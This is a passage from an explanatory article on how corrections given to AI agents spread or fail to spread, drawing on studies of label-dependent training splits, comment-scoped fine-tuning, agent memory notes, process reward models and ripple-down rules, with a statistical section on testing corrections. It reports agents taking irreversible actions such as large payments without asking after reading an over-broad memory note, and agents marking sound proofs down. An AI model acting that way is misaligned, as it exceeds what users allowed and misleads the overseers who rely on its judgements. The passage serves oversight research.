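where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities that Alice and Bob would give answer y to question x, and the weights w₁ and w₂ start at about one half each.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions marked "A". If the two characters earn average rewards r₁ and r₂ on those questions, training increases w₁r₁ + w₂r₂. Alice earns more, so w₁ rises towards 1. Their answers to questions marked "B" don't affect this sum. Accuracy on "A" questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on identical questions marked "B" fell from 40% to zero.

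The model had one billion parameters, but the pattern also appeared in larger models, including one with 27 billion, and when the two sets of questions came from different tests. In another version, the tasks were labelled with years from 2024 to 2027. Training on 2025 tasks improved the model on those, but it still did badly on 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 didn't help with 2027. An overseer who kept correcting such an agent on last year's trials would always see it improve on the corrected cases but still fail on new ones.

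Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately put the split into the model, so their results don't show how often ordinary training produces one. But the results show that a correction can change when an agent uses an ability without changing the ability itself. If the drug-trial agent stops asking about drop-outs in a new kind of report, it may still know how to count them.

### Comments that spread too far

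Written comments rarely specify where they apply. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) studied comments such as a request to leave emojis out of emails to one's boss. It tested models on requests where a comment applied, unrelated requests, and requests that only looked relevant. If the comment was about how to answer Python coding questions, a request of the last kind could be a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing.

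Their method, C3PO, turns one comment into training data. GPT-4 writes requests to which the comment applies, along with some near misses, and the researchers add unrelated requests from an existing collection. The model answers all of them, then revises its answers to the first group in line with the comment. Training minimises

L = L_prefer(comment applies) + λ₁L_keep(unrelated) + λ₂L_keep(near misses)

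The first term trains the model to prefer its revised answers to its original ones. The other two, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, train it to keep giving its original answers where the comment doesn't apply.

Stephan and colleagues compared methods on 100 comments, using a model with seven billion parameters. The table shows each method's score for following the comment (higher is better) and for changes elsewhere (lower is better). The combined score is the average of the first score and one minus the second.

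| Method | Followed the comment where it applied | Changed answers elsewhere | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the comment in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Same, but reason first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Train on revised answers only | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Train on revised answers and unchanged ones | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

Prompting the model to assess whether the comment applied halved the unwanted changes, but it also made the model fail to apply the comment more often where it was relevant. C3PO balanced the two better, though it still followed comments less closely than the model that had them in its prompt. C3PO also depends on GPT-4 to work out where the comment applies. If the statistician says only "ask about drop-outs", GPT-4 has to come up with the trial under anaesthetic as a similar case where the comment doesn't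 apply, and its training examples will be wrong if it can't infer why the question matters.

The model in that study is old and small, but far more capable models still apply comments too widely. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write notes to themselves for later sessions. While an agent did a minor chore, such as deleting an out-of-date file, a user told it to stop asking for confirmation. The agent wrote a note about this, and the researchers gave the note to a new session with a much more serious task, such as making a large payment. They measured how often the agent took an irreversible action without first asking or making a check that would have revealed a problem.

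Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 did this in fewer than 1% of attempts. With a note, Sonnet did it in 66–81% and Opus in 35–58%, depending on the set of tasks. The notes themselves were part of the problem, as a model judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. When users instead asked an agent to prioritize speed "here", only 32 of 575 notes tied the request to the current task.

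Liang and colleagues separate errors in writing a note from errors in using it. Suppose an agent applies a lesson in a situation where the original conversation doesn't justify it. If the note's wording covers that situation, the agent followed a note that was too broad. If it doesn't, the agent applied the lesson beyond the note's limits. An overseer can fix a broad note by editing it, but rewording won't necessarily stop an agent that ignores the limits of a good one.

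The researchers tested for the second error by giving agents the raw transcript of the conversation, which adds no broader wording. The rate of unsafe actions was still 10–60%, far higher than without any memory. For some models, transcripts were about as harmful as notes on tasks where the agent worked through a batch of decisions that someone had already reviewed. Ratings of how broad a note was also didn't consistently predict unsafe behaviour. Reading an agent's memory is therefore a poor substitute for testing how the agent behaves.

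In another of their experiments, which resembles the drug-trial case, users described a setback, such as a failed exam, after feedback had missed errors. They were frustrated that they had been reassured instead of corrected. Notes from these conversations made agents find flaws in sound arguments. Opus 4.7 did this in about 1% of cases without a note and 60% with one. The notes also led all five Claude models tested to give correct proofs lower marks. Telling the drug-trial agent to "be more sceptical of trial reports" could likewise make it find flaws in sound reports.

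### Step scores outside mathematics

Process reward models also have to generalize, because developers use them to score steps that nobody has marked. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that most of the evidence for them comes from mathematical reasoning. That evidence supports using them on steps that someone can check individually, but it doesn't show that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task, where every step may be correct in itself.

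The step checker that Fan and colleagues trained fits this pattern. Training raised its score by about 25 points on mathematics and 5 points on runs by tool-using agents, although the two benchmarks use different measures. A model that has learnt to spot an invalid line of algebra may have learnt little about whether a list of checks is complete. Before relying on such a checker for drug trials, an overseer should mark some of the agent's steps by hand and compare those marks with the checker's. The sample should include reviews that stop too early, since otherwise the checker could agree with the overseer on every step and still fail to notice when steps are missing.

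### Where to keep the correction

How far a correction spreads also depends on where the overseer stores it. A correction stored in the model's weights can capture patterns that nobody can put into words, but the overseer can't read, narrow or delete it. A correction in a written memory is easier to inspect, but the agent has to find the right entry and apply it properly.

In Saunders's example, a system that broke a vase records that vases are breakable. Saunders wanted the system's adjustable parts to be readable sentences like this entry. The next time the system looks up "vase", it finds the entry and takes more care. But if it handles a porcelain bowl and looks up "bowl", the entry won't appear, so the correction has fixed only vases. If it handles a steel vase, the entry will appear and make it needlessly careful. The wording that decides when an entry appears therefore matters as much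 as the advice in the entry.

*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared written memory with changed weights in a study of 30 people. Each person worked with an agent on 20 tasks, either writing abstracts for research papers or making data visualizations. They could send the agent messages and edit its plan, its finished files, its memory and the criteria for judging its work. Ten people used an agent that turned their corrections into written facts and procedures, ten used one that trained its weights to prefer the final version of the work over its own first attempt, and ten used one that didn't adapt.

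The researchers tested each adapting agent on every task before its user had corrected that task, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks. They then tested the final agents on 30 more tasks of the same type, without human help. The scores are the average share of criteria that the agent's work met.

| Storage and task | Later tasks: unadapted agent | Later tasks: adapted agent | Held-out tasks: unadapted agent | Held-out tasks: adapted agent |
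|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, abstracts | 81.7% | 85.4% | 90.2% | 93.5% |
| Memory, visualizations | 77.0% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 92.1% |
| Weights, abstracts | 82.8% | 86.5% | 88.0% | 93.0% |
| Weights, visualizations | 69.0% | 81.1% | 86.2% | 91.2% |

Both kinds of storage helped, and every gain was statistically significant. The gains on visualizations were much smaller on the held-out tasks, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the variety of those tasks. The two kinds of storage are hard to compare from these figures because different people used the two agents. Changing the weights had a practical advantage, since that agent had 63–88% less text to read than the one with a written memory.

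The researchers also used data from the agents that didn't adapt to build two memories, one from everything people had done and one from their messages alone. The first raised scores on visualizations from 66.4% to 75.6%, while the second raised them only to 68.0%. People's edits evidently contained information that their comments left out, which is good news for overseers who can't explain their corrections.

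Agents learned explicit conventions more easily than judgement. In the writing tasks, they learned 70–74% of what people taught them about surface form and terminology, but only 42–43% of the lessons on framing a problem and fitting the work to its context. Deciding whether a question about drop-outs makes sense for a given trial is more like the lessons on framing and context.

Corrections from different people didn't always combine well. When the researchers merged several users' written memories into one, performance on abstracts fell by 2.7 points overall and by 4.4 points on criteria that most users shared. The main results are also a weak test of a correction's limits, because the held-out tasks were new examples of familiar work and the scores don't separately count preferences that the agent used where they didn't apply.

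### Rules that carry their exceptions

A correction can also take the form of a rule with a stated scope. Ripple-down rules, which the computer scientists Compton and Jansen developed around 1990, build up that scope gradually from mistakes:

1. The system gives a wrong conclusion, and the expert supplies the right one.
2. The system shows the rule responsible, next to the earlier case that led someone to write it.
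3. The expert picks out a difference between the two cases that justifies a different conclusion.
4. The system adds this as an exception under the old rule and stores the new case with it.

The drug-trial overseer might start with the rule "If the trial follows patients over time, ask how many left each group," and store the original trial with it. When the rule fails on the crossover trial, the overseer compares that trial with the original and adds the exception "unless every patient takes both treatments, in which case ask what people were taking when they left." If the rule later fails on a trial that follows patients for only five minutes under anaesthetic, the overseer adds another exception for trials that nobody could leave.

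The system considers an exception only when the rule above it applies, so a bad exception can do damage only in those cases. It can't change the conclusion for the stored case, because the expert chose a condition that the stored case doesn't meet. It can still change the results for other old cases that reached the same rule, which is a reason to keep those and check them too.

Compton and Jansen thought that experts asked for their reasons tend to justify a conclusion in its context rather than report how they reached it. So in their method, called ripple-down rules, experts only have to say what makes two particular cases different. Pathologists in laboratories have used the method to write rules that add comments to test results, as part of their routine work.

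Pathology results suit the method because they are mostly named measurements that a program can compare. For a trial report, a person or a language model must first decide whether "every patient takes both treatments" is true, and may get it wrong. An agent that reads the rule along with its exceptions may apply them too broadly, as Liang and colleagues' agents did with raw transcripts. Software can prevent this by checking the conditions first and showing the agent only the instruction that applies.

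### Testing the correction

Wherever the overseer stores a correction, they can test it in the same way:

1. Before running anything, write down the kinds of case where the correction should apply and the kinds where it shouldn't.
2. Keep some whole kinds out of the correction process. If the agent has trained on any crossover trials, other crossover trials no longer show how it handles an unfamiliar design.
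3. Include near misses, such as the trial under anaesthetic.
4. Recheck cases that the agent handled correctly before the correction.
5. Run the corrected and uncorrected agents on the same cases, several times each, and count the changes in both directions.
6. If a failure leads to another correction, use new cases for the next test.

The overseer should count both the cases a correction fixes and the cases it breaks. If it fixes eight of 60 cases and breaks five others, someone who sees only that the total improved by three won't learn about the five new mistakes. The overseer should also report the cases where the correction applies separately from those where it doesn't, because an agent that asks about drop-outs every time, even when it shouldn't, will do perfectly on the first group.

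Suppose the corrected agent handles 60 held-out cases without a failure. If it really fails at a rate p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

When there are no failures, the limit is approximately three divided by the number of cases. A single failure among the 60 would raise it to about 7.7%. Getting it below 1% would require 299 cases without a failure.

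The calculation assumes that the overseer drew the cases independently and at random from the same source as the agent's later work. If all 60 are ordinary two-group trials, they put no upper limit on the agent's failure rate for crossover trials. If crossover trials make up a fifth of the later work and the agent gets every one wrong, its overall failure rate could be as high as 0.8 × 4.9% + 0.2 × 100%, or about 24%, even though it got all 60 test cases right. Testing more cases of the kind that people can check also cannot rule out an agent that is right only on those cases.

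Testing more kinds of trial helps, but leaves fewer cases of each. If the agent gets a perfect score on ten cases from each of six kinds, its failure rate on any one kind could still be as high as about 26%. For kinds the agent has never met, the sample size is six kinds, not 60 cases. Even if the overseer had chosen those six at random from all the kinds that will ever come up, and the agent had mastered every one, it could still fail on up to 39% of the rest.
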